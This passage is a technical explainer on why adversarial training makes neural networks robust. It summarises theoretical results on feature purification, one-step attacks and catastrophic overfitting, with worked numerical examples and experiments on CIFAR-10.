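The columns of M are d patterns that form an orthonormal basis, like the wavelets of the sparsifying front end. The vector z contains the amount of each pattern, and ξ is noise. About k of the d entries of z are non-zero, where k is less than √d, and the non-zero entries have absolute values between 1/√k and 1. The entries are independent, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. The label is the sign of w*·z, where the entries of w* all have similar absolute values.

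Without noise, a linear classifier can label every input correctly, but it can't be robust. If it gives weight vᵢ to pattern i, its score is typically about ‖v‖₂/√d, because each zᵢ² averages about 1/d. A perturbation of length τ can change the score by τ‖v‖₂, so a length of a few times 1/√d is enough to change most predictions, whatever the weights are.

A non-linear classifier can ignore small coefficients. If it counts a pattern only when its coefficient's absolute value is at least 1/(2√k), about k patterns contribute to the score instead of d. The classifier then withstands perturbations much shorter than 1/√k, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that no classifier can withstand perturbations of a larger order than 1/√k.

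For example, let d be 10,000 and k be 25, with every entry of w* equal to 1 and every non-zero coefficient equal to ±0.2, and suppose an input has a score of 1. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 can change each of the 10,000 coefficients by 0.0005, which changes the linear score by 5 and flips the prediction. The thresholded classifier ignores coefficients below 0.1 in magnitude, so the attacker can change its score only through the 25 active coefficients. Changing each of those by 0.01 changes the score by 0.25, which is too little to flip the prediction. A linear analysis of this task would wrongly suggest that no defence can work at this budget.

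### What training does to the weights

Allen-Zhu and Li train a network with slightly more than d hidden units. Apart from a little smoothing noise, each unit computes

ReLU(w·x − b) − ReLU(−w·x − b)

which is zero unless the absolute value of w·x exceeds the threshold b. The network adds up the units' outputs, and training changes only the hidden weights w.

After ordinary training, many units respond mainly to one pattern, as they should, but each also has a small weight, on the order of k/d, on every other pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call this part the dense mixture. It has little effect on ordinary inputs, which contain only about k patterns, but an attacker can add a little of all d patterns at once, and the small weights then add up to a large effect. Gradient descent keeps adding to the mixture because its direction correlates with the label, and more training data would not prevent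 this. The direction is also the same for independently trained networks, which explains why an attack on one works on another.

Adversarial training removes enough of the mixture to make the network robust and changes the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size. This removal is the "feature purification" in the paper's title.

The exact radii depend on the norm. Ignoring constants and very small powers of d, they are:

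| Classifier | ℓ2 perturbations | ℓ∞ perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on FGM examples | Withstands all up to 1/√k | Withstands all up to 1/k^1.75 |
| Network after ordinary training | Fails at √d/k² | Fails at 1/k² |
| Linear classifier | Fails at 1/√d | Fails at 1/k^100, for very small k |

The ℓ∞ results also require each pattern to be concentrated on few features. For both norms, the appendix proves that adversarial training beats ordinary training when k is between d^0.3334 and d^0.3999. If d is a million and k is 145, the ℓ2 radii in the table are 0.083 for adversarial training, 0.048 for ordinary training and 0.001 for linear classifiers, for a signal of length about 1. At this size, adversarial training therefore has a modest advantage over ordinary training and a large one over linear classifiers.

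Polynomials of constant degree also fail against ℓ∞ perturbations, as does the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network as a linear function of its weights near their random starting values. At a radius of 1/k^100, these models do essentially no better than guessing. This radius cannot be much below 1/d, because the classifier w*·z withstands smaller perturbations on most inputs. The result can therefore hold only when k is at most about d^0.01, well outside the range in which Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training fails. They say in the abstract that low-complexity models fail at "this same radius", but the ℓ∞ theorems do not prove all three rows of the table for the same data. The ℓ2 argument against linear classifiers has no such restriction on k.

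### Why training against one step is enough

For a trained network of this kind, Allen-Zhu and Li compare the true output at x + δ with the output it would have if every ReLU kept the state it has at x. This frozen network is linear in δ. They prove that for most inputs the two outputs differ by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/log d, for every δ within the radius. The rest of the proof is short:

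1. The loss on FGM examples is small after training, so for most inputs the margin at the FGM point is at least 10.
2. The frozen network's margin at that point is at least 9, because the two differ by less than 1 when d is large.
3. FGM finds the worst perturbation of a linear function, so the frozen margin is at least 9 for every allowed perturbation.
4. The true margin is then at least 8 for every allowed perturbation.

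A failed one-step attack proves robustness if it leaves a margin above 2γ, where γ is at most 1. Different inputs activate different units, so the network as a whole is far from linear, but a linear analysis around a single input is accurate.

The third step needs an attack that is optimal on the linear approximation. Allen-Zhu and Li show that training against any sufficiently regular attack of the same size makes the network robust to that attack. If the attack is poor, the network can resist it without losing all of the dense mixture, and stronger attacks may still succeed.

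The frozen network is a good approximation because the thresholds keep most units from switching. Most units' inputs start well below the threshold b, and a perturbation within the radius changes most inputs by less than a tenth of b. Only about a fraction k/d of units are close enough to b to switch, and the smoothing noise makes them respond gradually.

### Differences from networks that collapse

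Allen-Zhu and Li prove, rather than assume, that γ stays small during training. In their analysis, adversarial training starts from a network that has already had ordinary training, uses a very small learning rate and stops after a set number of steps. These conditions keep the weights close to their starting values, which in turn keeps γ small. FGSM training of a deep network usually starts from random weights and lasts for many epochs, and nothing keeps the weights in a region where the loss is nearly linear.

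The training algorithm also has no control over the output weights, which are all fixed at 1, or the thresholds, which follow a preset schedule. But in the four-filter network that collapsed on CIFAR-10, training enlarged the output weights of one filter, and a little noise switched on many of its inactive ReLUs. The number of inactive units therefore matters less than how close they are to switching. A theorem about catastrophic overfitting would have to let the weights grow until perturbations within the budget could switch many units, which this proof rules out.

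The guarantee also holds only with high probability for large d. Deep networks can be far less predictable. In a control experiment on CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) trained three networks with FGSM and an extra penalty on changes in the class scores, varying only the random seed. One run collapsed, while the other two reached 49.34% accuracy under AutoAttack.

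Allen-Zhu and Li trained residual networks and AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with four or seven steps of PGD, so their experiments do not test the theorem's one-step claim about FGM. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a 34-layer residual network had 0.0% robust accuracy after ordinary training and 46.0% after further adversarial training. Most units' weights stayed closely aligned with those from ordinary training, as the theory predicts. These results support purification as a description of adversarial training in deep networks.

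### Strong and weak features in a convolutional network

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyses one-step training on data that look more like images. Each input consists of many patches, a few of which contain a strong feature of the correct class, such as a cat's ear, while the rest contain a weak one, such as fur texture. The attacker's ℓ∞ budget is about the size of a weak feature, so an attack can erase the weak features but barely reduces the strong ones.

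The network has one convolutional layer with a smoothed ReLU, which rises like the cube of its input near zero. Early in training, a filter therefore learns a feature at a speed proportional to the sum of the feature's cubed strengths over the patches. For example, suppose an image contains a strong feature in one patch, with strength 5, and a weak feature in 1,000 patches, with strength 1 in each. The sums are 125 and 1,000, so the network learns the weak feature faster. If an attack reduces the feature strength in every patch by 0.9, the sums become about 69 and 1, and the network learns the strong feature faster.

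Li and Li prove that networks mainly learn the weak features under ordinary training, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the strong features. The training attack is one step of gradient descent on the correct class's score. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers agree with this account.

The data resemble the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues used, with one strong feature and many weak ones. Li and Li's network can fit the training data in either a robust or a non-robust way, depending on the training method. A linear model may not allow both. Li and Li point out that for two classes with normally distributed features and ℓ2 attacks, ordinary and adversarial training of a linear classifier converge to the same direction, so a linear analysis of such data would suggest that adversarial training is unnecessary.

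More recent work applies this kind of analysis to other questions about adversarial training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies networks that learn from the outputs of a robust teacher network and explains why a very robust teacher can fail to make its student more robust. It also describes a 2025 analysis by Li and Li that attributes the gap between robust training and test accuracy to memorisation. That gap is closer to robust overfitting than to catastrophic overfitting.
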